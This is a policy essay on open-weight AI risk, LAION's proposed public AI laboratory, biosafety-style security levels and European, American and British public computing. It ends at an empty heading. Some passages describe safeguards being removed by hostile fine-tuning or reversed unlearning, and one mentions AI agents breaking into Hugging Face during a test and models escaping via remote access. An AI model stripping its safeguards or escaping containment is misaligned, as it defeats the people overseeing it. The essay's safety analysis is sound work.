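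### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI considered both irreversibility and marginal risk when it decided whether to release gpt-oss. Developers had usually tested how often an open model refused dangerous requests, which is of limited use if anyone can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to measure how dangerous a malicious user could make the model.

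The team, all at OpenAI, played the part of a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in two areas, biology and hacking, and then compared it with other models. They did not release the retrained versions. The test had four main results:

- The retrained model almost never refused a dangerous request, and lost little or none of its general ability.
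- In biology it beat o3, an older closed model from OpenAI, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It did well on written questions, but fell far short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
- SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests with the team. On average the retrained model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1.
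- In hacking it also did worse than o3.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach that level. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release.

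This is much better evidence than LAION or its critics had in 2023. The team did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do with them, which makes the result look worse for OpenAI than it should. The baseline is a bigger problem, because OpenAI justified its release partly by pointing to models that other companies had released. OpenAI also designed the test, ran it and made the release decision.

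OpenAI asked outsiders to check the method. METR (2025) reviewed an early draft and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, while METR counted eight, including five of the six it considered most urgent. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but did not reveal what they were or how it had chosen them.

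METR's job was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask whether it should release the weights at all. METR did not examine what would happen if somebody with more money than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model extensively and published the result. That seems a serious omission, because a start-up that meant no harm might still make a dangerous model available to everyone.

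The result was probably right for gpt-oss in August 2025, but it is of little help in judging newer open models. Tse and colleagues also write that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open weights. They suggest that developers should apply stricter limits to open models than to closed ones, because developers cannot correct a mistake after an open model is released.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes to a similar view. Its experts considered that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the extra risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. For more capable models, they recommended that developers test what bad actors could do by retraining the model and evaluate the risk before releasing it, a condition that LAION's petition does not include.

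### Attempts to build in safeguards that last

If developers could build safeguards that nobody could remove, much of the objection to open weights would disappear, but the methods they apply to finished models have had discouraging results. One of them, unlearning, tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says researchers have reversed it by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that even the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one round of adjustments to the weights.

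O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning the dangerous material. The team, mostly from EleutherAI and AISI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got the full data. For the others, an automatic filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main dataset. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

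The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the dangerous topics and equally well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards the team had added after training.

This is promising, but there are several reasons for caution:

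- The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.
- None of the safeguards in the study, alone or together, withstood attackers who combined several methods.
- The models were small, and the team did not try to make them competitive with the best models of that size.
- To avoid spreading dangerous information, the test used harmless questions about related biology.

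The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the Singapore Consensus both cite a tenfold improvement from filtering, but they appear to rely on this one experiment.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result when it filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful content and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in this way, but it did about as well. They did suggest that attackers might not gain much by training the model on the missing text.

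Casper and colleagues think filtering can work, though it seems to work better for whole fields of science than for very narrow topics or general attitudes, such as a willingness to refuse harmful requests. Filtering out hacking knowledge may be harder still, because people need much the same knowledge to defend a computer system as to attack it.

They also complain that companies often do not report how much data they filtered, so nobody can work out why *Deep Ignorance* and gpt-oss gave such different results. This supports LAION's position. O'Brien and colleagues worked with an open dataset and published their models and code, so other researchers can find out what made the filter work. Researchers cannot do the same for gpt-oss, even though anyone can download it, so open data and methods can matter more than open weights for research on safeguards.

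*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which looks for a middle path between open and closed models, describes built-in safeguards as promising but "early-stage and technically demanding". For now, developers have to assume that a determined attacker can undo any safeguards they publish.

### Structured access as a middle course

Structured access, which the AAAI leaders asked for in 2023, offers some of the benefits of openness while the developer keeps the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts models by level of access. The table adapts these levels and adds supervised research.

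| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Can the developer withdraw or fix the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or app | Use the finished product | Yes |
| API | Send requests from their own programs | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's machines | Yes |
| Supervised research | Study the model more deeply under agreed conditions | Yes, if the weights stay with the developer |
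| Open weights | Run, alter and copy the model | No |
| Open weights, data and code | Also study the training and try to reproduce it | No |

The LLaMA weights that Meta gave to approved researchers in early 2023 soon circulated freely online. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as evidence that restrictions on who may use published weights are hard to enforce.

Seger and colleagues recommended structured access for researchers and auditors, and staged release, in which a developer opens a model to gradually larger groups while watching for problems. They wanted governments to enforce such rules when the stakes were high enough. Their main reason for starting cautiously, which is persuasive, is that keeping a safe model closed for six months only delays research by six months, while a developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back.

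METR's review of gpt-oss illustrates some of the problems with structured access. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR reports that the approval requirement did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI also did not disclose its danger thresholds. An outside reviewer in this position needs the company's permission to check its work and relies on the company for much of the information.

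Closed models also have practical drawbacks for researchers. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire them, and that safety filters make some research impossible, such as simulating realistic conversations that include insults. Closed models are also less secure than the table might suggest, because researchers have removed the safeguards of some of them too, by fine-tuning them through an API, though the company can notice such an attempt and block the customer.

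A more basic difficulty is who decides when a model moves to the next level. If the company decides, it can keep the model at the first level for as long as it likes for commercial reasons and call this caution. For example, outsiders could not tell whether competition or safety mattered more in OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4.

LAION could have offered a better answer than the companies did. The public laboratory it wanted could have trained the models, let qualified researchers from any country study the weights and data on the laboratory's machines, and published each model once independent experts had tested it. Howard's objection would then have lost much of its force, because full access would no longer have belonged to a few companies. But LAION would have had to accept that some models might never become open source.

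## Safety laboratories with graded security

LAION's plan included safety laboratories for dangerous research but no rule for keeping a dangerous model inside them. Schuhmann and colleagues proposed that the laboratories have "well-defined security levels" like those in biology. Internationally renowned experts would do high-risk development there under regulations from democratic institutions, design countermeasures, and share their results with researchers and the public. The wording suggests that the laboratories would do some of the risky work themselves as well as inspect other people's models.

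LAION published very little else about these laboratories. *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, from April 2023, doesn't mention security levels and only asks for the highest-risk systems to be tested in a sandbox, a closed-off computer system, with "robust security controls". In *Top researchers on the AI Act*, two of LAION's founders gave Hahn the example of a foundation model that analyses other models and checks them against safety criteria as a possible countermeasure. This could be very useful, but a model that is good at finding weaknesses in other models would also help people exploit them, so it might need a high security level itself.

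LAION may have written so little because security levels cannot address Schuhmann's main worries. Smith reports that he was less concerned about an AI "breaking out" than about upheaval in workplaces and inequality if large companies dominated the technology.

### How biosafety levels work

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) define four biosafety levels in a joint manual. Each level sets requirements for working practices, safety equipment and building design, adding to those of the level below. The table condenses a summary by Lab Manager, a trade magazine, with details from Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* and Florida State University's *BSL-4*.

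| Level | Typical agents | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-understood microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Open benches, hand-washing, trained staff |
| 2 | Microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard | Controlled access, ventilated safety cabinets for work that splashes or makes aerosols |
| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when somebody inhales them | Cabinets for all open work, double doors, air that flows only inwards |
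| 4 | Dangerous agents without a vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Isolated building or zone, sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, a shower on the way out |

A biosafety level applies to the work a laboratory does with a microbe, rather than to the microbe itself. A separate scale sorts microbes into four risk groups, and the laboratory then considers what its staff will do with them. According to Lab Manager, laboratories handle HIV at level 2 for routine tests on patients' samples, but at a higher level when they grow or concentrate the virus.

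The scientists in charge share responsibility for this assessment with their institution's safety committees, according to *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the manual. A committee approves genetic engineering work. When scientists lack the information to judge a risk, the chapter recommends considering extra safeguards until they have more data. Florida State University applies the same principle to close relatives of level 4 agents, which start at level 4 and can move down once enough is known. The chapter also warns against excessive caution, because staff may get around safeguards they find unnecessary.

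The current manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, describes itself as a guide to best practice and not a regulation. The NIH's rules on genetic engineering have more force because any institution that takes NIH money for such research must follow them. Governments could similarly have made safety rules a condition of funding LAION's facility.

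### Applying the levels to AI

An AI facility would also need one scale for classifying models by what they can do, such as whether they could help a novice make a known pathogen, and another for classifying experiments. Asking a model prepared questions on an isolated machine is fairly safe. Retraining it to stop refusing dangerous requests, or letting it act as an agent with a network connection, is riskier, so the same model could need different security levels for different experiments.

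Virologists usually know which virus they are handling, but developers do not fully know what a model can do until they have trained it. Anthropic compared this to a new car that might suddenly develop the ability to fire a rocket boost. The nearest parallel in biology is an engineered microbe, since researchers have sometimes made microbes more virulent without expecting to. *Biological Risk Assessment* therefore treats the assessment as something to update throughout the research. The AI facility would similarly have to set a provisional level before training and test the model at intervals.

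A committee would assign the security levels. The board that Schuhmann wanted for allocating computing time would be a poor choice, because most of its members would want to use the models. Specialists in biology and computer security who had no use for the models would be better, and LAION's "regulations from democratic institutions" could have given them the final say.

The comparison with biological laboratories is most awkward on the question of what may leave the laboratory. Virologists publish papers about Marburg virus, but they don't distribute the virus with them. For the most dangerous agents, American law also requires registration, security checks on staff and an inventory. In AI, the research findings correspond to the paper and the model's weights to the virus, and LAION had promised to publish both.

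Researchers would also have wanted to use the facility remotely. Jitsev told Hahn that a machine able to train a rival to GPT-4 had to be in one place, but that groups could work on it from many places. Hahn mentions BigScience as a model, a project whose members shared a French supercomputer to train the open language model BLOOM. Remote access would suit the lower security levels. At the highest level, a thief could use any remote connection to steal the model, or the model could use it to escape. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. Biosafety rules offer little help here because viruses, unlike AI agents, do not search their laboratories for weaknesses.

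### A model that proves dangerous in testing

Suppose the facility trains a language model somewhat stronger than GPT-4 and intends to publish it.

1. The committee predicts the model's abilities from smaller ones and provisionally assigns it to level 2.
2. Halfway through training, a scheduled test shows that it knows much more about pathogens than expected. The committee moves it to level 3 and cuts off remote access to the weights.
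3. The finished model refuses dangerous requests. Testers then retrain it as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and it stops refusing. It now gives people with an ordinary biology degree substantial help in making a known pathogen.
4. The committee moves it to level 4. The weights stay on a machine with no outside connection, where a few vetted experts continue to study them.
5. The experts work on countermeasures. They could warn companies that make DNA to order, build a filter that catches similar requests to other models, or train a replacement without the dangerous biology.

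The replacement model is the best outcome for LAION because the facility could publish it if it passed the same tests. But it would require a second training run and might fail, since filtering training data has had mixed results.

The facility could at least publish exactly how it filtered the data. Companies hide such details because they worry about competition and copyright, according to a researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

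The original model would have to stay inside. So would some of its training data and code, because any company with enough chips could use them to build the same model again. LAION's promises therefore fit together like this:

| Promises | Can the facility keep both? |
|---|---|
| Open models and published results | Yes |
| Containment and published results | Mostly, if somebody checks the results before publication |
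| Containment and open models | Yes for different models, no for the same one |
| Containment and open training data | Not where the data would help others rebuild a contained model |

The second row needs a check because a finding can itself be dangerous. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, give the example of a safety method that gets the same ability out of a smaller, easier-to-understand model. Applying that method to the largest existing models could make them much more capable.

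LAION could have resolved most of the conflict by promising to publish only models below a certain level. *Beyond the Binary* takes a similar approach, supporting openness where developers can manage the risks. But LAION set no threshold. It said its laboratories would study developments that would "predictably" harm society "according to broad scientific consensus", but did not define either term.

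This is a poor trigger for containment. In the example above, the experts might well disagree about how much the model helps a novice, and by the time the wider field agreed, the weights could have been public for years. In biosafety, by contrast, doubt is a reason for more protection. LAION itself complained in its letter to the European Parliament that the draft law's definition of "general purpose AI" lacked "broad scientific consensus". If researchers could not agree on what general-purpose AI was, they would probably not agree quickly on whether one such model would harm society.

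### CERN-style plans that chose secrecy

In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis used the comparison with CERN for nearly the opposite plan. They proposed a treaty that would impose a worldwide moratorium on training AI above a set amount of computation, with their proposed consortium, MAGIC, as the only exception. Miotti worked at Conjecture, the company that Connor Leahy had co-founded.

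They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which would have made an open rival to GPT-4 illegal. The public machine at Jülich could reach the limit in under a month at 35% utilisation, and the 100,000 accelerators LAION requested could reach it in about a day, even with the older A100 chips.

Member governments would have cloud companies block larger training runs, and would restrict chip exports to countries that did not comply. Inside MAGIC, scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make provably safe versions. They would build more capable models only if this worked, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough.

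The security measures would resemble those of a nuclear weapons programme more than those of CERN. Computers would have no connection to the internet, staff would face background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and anyone who broke a non-disclosure agreement could go to prison. Staff would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same consortium, with security clearances and closed-off facilities, and says the consortium would allow democratic oversight.

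Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. It is a bad example because Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the bomb.

They also acknowledge that centralising safety research and keeping it secret could slow it down, so they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure. They note that a computing limit becomes less useful as developers learn to train strong models with fewer operations, and that there is little evidence for the safer designs on which the plan depends. They leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

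| | LAION's facility | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who may train powerful models | Anyone | Only the consortium |
| Who sees the weights | Everyone | Vetted staff |
| What the public gets | Models, data and results | Vetted discoveries and a share of the economic gains |
| Main gain | Many people can check and use the models | The consortium can withhold or withdraw a dangerous model |
| Main loss | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | Few outsiders can check the consortium |

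MAGIC would solve the problem in the hypothetical case, because the model would never have been due for release. But it would create a much more powerful monopoly than the one LAION feared, controlled by governments instead of companies. Elected politicians could oversee its budget and rules, but would struggle to judge research that even their own scientists could not read. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also favours a monopoly, but only with safeguards that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. That condition seems necessary but hard to guarantee.

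The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, also supported work on a central facility. Its *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a $15,000 grant to Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, for a design that combines a monitoring agency with a joint project to train the most advanced models. Under his proposal, only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could import large numbers of chips. A later European plan, the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, takes a middle position, with several security levels and an "adaptive" approach to open source.

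### Safety institutes since November 2023

No government built either kind of laboratory. Britain and the United States instead announced AI safety institutes in the first days of November 2023, around an international summit at Bletchley Park. There is no evidence that LAION's petition influenced them. The British institute grew out of a taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that Hogarth had already proposed his own CERN-like project. He made the case for it in a Financial Times essay, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", but LAION did not share his aim of slowing AI development.

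The institutes do part of what LAION wanted. Government experts test advanced models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. But the institutes rely on agreements with companies for access to closed models, and they have no large training facility and no power to veto a release. In July 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) had already warned that a joint safety project might struggle to get adequate access to the most capable models. Chatham House, a British policy institute, thought a CERN-like body would need privileged access to the companies' models and training data.

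In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both were still testing models in 2026. They jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its Chinese developer was due to publish the weights, which is roughly when LAION's laboratories would have needed to act, but the institutes could only report what they found.

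AISI also came close to LAION's idea, on a small scale, when it helped train the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. The models were small, so publishing them was easy to reconcile with containment.

### Graded levels inside companies

The closest parallel to LAION's security levels came from Anthropic, which keeps its model weights private. In September 2023 the company introduced "AI safety levels", which it said in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* were loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels. If a model showed certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. It credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with suggesting this type of policy. The levels probably resemble LAION's because both plans borrowed from biology.

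In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic committed under its original policy to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their release, if safeguards fell behind, until it could comply with the relevant level. The petition did not address this hypothetical case as clearly.

Anthropic has since loosened the rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the safety levels only as a description of current safeguards. For future abilities, the company found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and now asks developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe. It promises to delay development if it clearly leads its competitors, or if they all have strong safety measures and it does not. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it did pause some of its training in August 2026.

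Anthropic argues, much as LAION did against the pause letter, that if one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. LAION concluded that governments should build an open public laboratory, whereas Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide whether each leading developer's safety case is good enough.

Anthropic's thresholds are much more specific than "broad scientific consensus". One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, has been harder to define, and the company revised it in April and July 2026.

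Outside reviewers now examine some of Anthropic's risk reports and publish their comments. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see almost everything it removes from the public version. This is better than a company assessing itself in private. But unlike a biosafety committee, which can refuse to approve an experiment, the reviewers cannot stop a release.

By April 2026 the leading companies were increasingly restricting access to their most capable models, such as GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, because of hacking and biology risks, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a summary of a TIME article. The companies choose who gets access, much as Schuhmann's board would have done with its "basic security checks", but approved users still do not get the weights or the training data.

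## Public computing for AI since 2023

No government has built the facility LAION described. The European Union (EU) has come closest, with a network of public supercomputers and a tender for sites as large as the one LAION wanted, but by the end of November 2026 it had not chosen anyone to build them. The United States and Britain set up smaller national schemes. The strongest fully open model trained on a public machine came from Switzerland, a country the petition was not addressed to.

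### Europe's supercomputers and the AI Factories

The EU buys supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which it set up with participating states in 2018. EuroHPC pays up to half the price of each machine, and the host country and its partners pay the rest.

Eight EuroHPC systems with 30,324 GPUs were running in January 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). The purchase budgets for these and several forthcoming machines totaled about €1.23 billion, excluding running costs, and the EU's share was €578 million. The Centre for Future Generations had counted about 32,000 chips in 2024, most of them from an older generation, so the operational total had barely changed in more than a year. The small drop probably comes from different counting methods.

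The largest addition is JUPITER, which opened at Jülich in September 2025 and cost €500 million, according to Techzine's *JUPITER is Europe’s fastest supercomputer*. The reference article *European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* lists 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips in JUPITER, each joining a GPU of the H100's generation to a conventional processor. This is less than a quarter of the 100,000 chips LAION asked for, but the petition did not specify a type, and JUPITER has about three quarters of the raw speed of 100,000 A100s. At 35% utilisation it could repeat GPT-4's training in about four weeks, compared with a year and a half on the older Jülich machine that LAION used.

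JUPITER ranked fifth in the November 2026 TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The ranking is a poor guide to AI computing power because it is based on a test of scientific calculation and companies rarely enter their AI data centres.

The EU's next step was the AI Factories, each of which combines a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training courses and staff who help companies use it. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a presentation from March, lists 19 selected sites and 13 "Antennas", which are national support centres that use another country's machine remotely. The programme includes 15 new supercomputers and one major upgrade, and should multiply Europe's public AI computing by five. The largest sites should have about 25,000 chips each.

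EuroHPC says the AI Factories and Antennas have "mobilised" €2.6 billion, a word that covers commitments as well as payments. Data Center Dynamics reported that when EuroHPC chose the first seven sites, it expected five new machines by the end of 2026, in Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Sweden. It signed the contract for the German machine, in Stuttgart, only in March 2026. On 31 August it selected Bull to supply the Finnish machine, LUMI-AI, under a contract worth €387.8 million (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* describes this as the sixth AI Factory procurement contract. Most of the 16 planned systems therefore had no supplier eight months into 2026, the year the sites were supposed to start opening.

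EuroHPC's announcements do not always distinguish machines it has ordered from machines it has installed. Its press release of 30 July 2026 includes Alice Recoque, a French supercomputer, among 12 machines it "has already deployed", but its November release gives 2027 as the machine's arrival date.

### The gigafactory tender

The European Commission announced its plan for AI gigafactories in February 2025. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the plan to a CERN for AI and spoke of about 100,000 advanced chips per site. The plan as announced sounds very much like the machine LAION proposed, but the July 2026 tender specifies something rather different.

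The Commission divided the tender into two lots. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives their minimum sizes, and El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives the funding and the latest deadline for the large sites.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
| Accelerators per site | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
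| EU money per site | Up to €500 million | Up to €1 billion |
| Deadline for bids, as of 30 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

If all seven sites went ahead, they would have at least 600,000 accelerators between them. Only the three large ones would reach LAION's number.

Private companies will build and operate the AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the EU and national governments as an "anchor customer", which promises in advance to buy computing time so that investors will take the risk of building. The governments will own none of the hardware but will receive a guaranteed share of the computing time in return for their money.

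The planned investment in the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion, with €10 billion from public funds and the rest from industry. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, while another €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that the member states have not agreed. The EU limits its share to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match it. By the end of July, 18 of the 27 EU governments had pledged about €3 billion in total, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which relays a report by Politico. The Dutch government wrote that its budget had no room for the commitment.

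The expected public funding is about €4 billion, within the $1 billion to $5 billion that Schuhmann suggested. He wanted to spend it on one machine, but the EU is spreading it over as many as seven.

The tender is also running late. Bids were originally due on 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline had moved to 3 December because nobody had submitted a bid. The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies usually submit large bids at the last moment. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the deadline was later moved to February because governments needed more time to get the money through their national budgets. The Commission then gave bidders for the large sites until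 30 December.

Several groups are preparing bids. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* names consortia that include Telefónica and Santander in Spain and Orange and Iliad in France, while Deutsche Telekom was considering a bid but had doubts about the economics. The Nordic and Baltic group led by Telia would spread its chips across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, which would help with resilience and electricity supply, but the distances would make a single very large training run harder.

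Three participants in the process told the news portal Reporter that they were increasingly sceptical, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. They said few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also objected to splitting capacity equally between training and running models, saying demand was roughly 30% for training and 70% for use. These companies are anonymous and have an interest in better terms, but if they are right about demand, that also counts against LAION's assumption that many small firms would want to train models on a public machine. Most may only want to use or slightly adapt models trained by others.

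EuroHPC plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects the sites to open within 18 months, so the first would start operating around the second half of 2028, more than five years after the petition.

### Who may use the machines

By January 2026, EuroHPC had given 2,334 projects time on its supercomputers, a total of about 145 million node hours since the end of 2021. A node is one server within a supercomputer. Ordinary scientific projects that need large amounts of time go through peer review, which takes four months, or six for the largest requests. Reviews of AI projects take about a month, and researchers who only want to test their code can get access within two weeks. Companies have their own routes, such as "playground" and "fast lane", and EuroHPC gives priority to start-ups and other small firms.

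This is close to what LAION asked for in principle. Researchers apply, several countries pay, and nobody needs a contract with an American company. But the average project received only about 62,000 node hours. A EuroHPC GPU node has just under four GPUs, so this would be roughly 240,000 GPU hours if every node had GPUs. Mehdi Cherti had estimated that a comparatively small pre-training run would take 300,000. About two thirds of EuroHPC's nodes have no GPUs, so the real average is much lower. A few projects received far more, but most researchers can use the network only to study and adapt models, not to train a large one from scratch.

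The gigafactories, the nearest equivalent to LAION's public laboratory, could change this, since they are also meant to serve researchers, public bodies and small companies in the participating states. But they have to attract paying customers. The tender documents also allow "hyperscalers", large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to act as anchor customers, particularly in the first phase, and to serve their own users under their own rules. Open Future points out that these are the same companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Bidders who depend on a few large customers must present a plan for finding European ones, though carrying it out may be difficult.

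The published summary of the call asks for energy efficiency, sovereignty and competitiveness, but does not require users to publish the weights or training data of their models. A start-up could therefore use publicly supported computing to build a closed model, and would often have good commercial reasons to do so.

Elected governments have some indirect control over the network. EuroHPC's board consists of the Commission, the participating states and three private members. In January 2026 it had 38 participating states, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom. The United States and Australia, two of the petition's five addressees, are not on the board. The law that extended EuroHPC's mandate to gigafactories was a Council regulation, a type of law that national governments decide on and the European Parliament only gives an opinion on. Parliament does vote on the EU's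 budget. This arrangement resembles the first of the two readings of LAION's petition, in which politicians approve the money and specialists run the machine, and it gives elected members no say over individual training runs.

### RAISE and the comparison with CERN

In her July 2024 programme for the next Commission, von der Leyen also promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The proposal became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million.

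RAISE is a virtual institute that is supposed to connect researchers, data and funding across existing institutions. It draws on CERN's reputation for cooperation but has no shared machine of its own. Its focus is also different, because the Commission mainly wants scientists in fields such as medicine and climate research to make better use of AI. Part of the plan was to spend €600 million of research money on scientists' access to computing, including time in the gigafactories, which do not exist yet.

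In a plan published in 2024, the Centre for Future Generations called for €30–35 billion over three years, with a central campus for researchers and one to five computing centres. It argued that advanced AI needed more investment than any single European government or company could provide, and that the EU was wasting its resources by spreading them thinly. At the time, a single EuroHPC supercomputer could acquire at most about 5,000 next-generation Nvidia chips, while Google had ordered 400,000. Microsoft reportedly wanted 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2024, more than fifty times the number in the whole EuroHPC network.

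The gigafactory programme has almost the same headline figure of €30 billion. But the think tank wanted the money for one institution with a scientific mission, whereas the EU hopes to attract most of it from private investors for up to seven separate businesses. One argument for the EU's choice is that companies with their own money at stake are likely to be more careful about building machines nobody will use. But they are also less likely to spend it on safety research that has no customers.

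### The United States and Britain

The American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). By January 2023, two months before LAION's petition, a federal task force had completed a plan for it that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and about 25 companies and non-profits.

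The pilot, which has no supercomputer of its own, matches American researchers with spare time on federal machines and with donations from companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hundreds of projects have received computing this way. It is a sensible way to start quickly, but researchers depend partly on the companies whose power worried LAION. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to make the resource permanent, did not pass in the 2023–24 Congress, and its supporters reintroduced it in 2025.

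In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a larger machine, Solstice, which it planned to build with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the number LAION asked for, and each is several times as fast as the chips of early 2023. But it is a national project for American science, with no foreign co-owners and no promise to publish the resulting models.

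Britain has a more modest public network, the AI Research Resource, which an official review recommended in early March 2023, before LAION's petition. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 GH200 chips. A second machine, Dawn in Cambridge, started with about 1,000 Intel GPUs. British academics and small companies can apply for free computing time, and the AI Security Institute also uses the network.

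British plans also show that a change of government can disrupt public computing. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced but not funded, including a large supercomputer in Edinburgh. It restored the Edinburgh machine in June 2025 with up to £750 million, and promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. An international facility with a treaty and fixed contributions would have been harder to cancel, which is an advantage of the CERN model that LAION did not mention.

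| Programme | Chips installed | Money | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC, including JUPITER | About 54,000 | €1.23 billion in purchase budgets | Researchers, public bodies and companies in participating states |
| EU gigafactories | None | €1 billion committed by the EU, about €3 billion pledged by states | Planned for the same groups and for global customers |
| NAIRR pilot, United States | None of its own | Federal funds and company donations | American researchers and teachers |
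| AI Research Resource, Britain | About 6,500 in its first two machines | £225 million for Isambard-AI | British researchers and small companies |

The EuroHPC total is the January 2026 count for machines then open to users, plus JUPITER's chips. It excludes LISA, which EuroHPC inaugurated in June 2026 as an upgrade to the Italian supercomputer Leonardo.

### Open models from public machines

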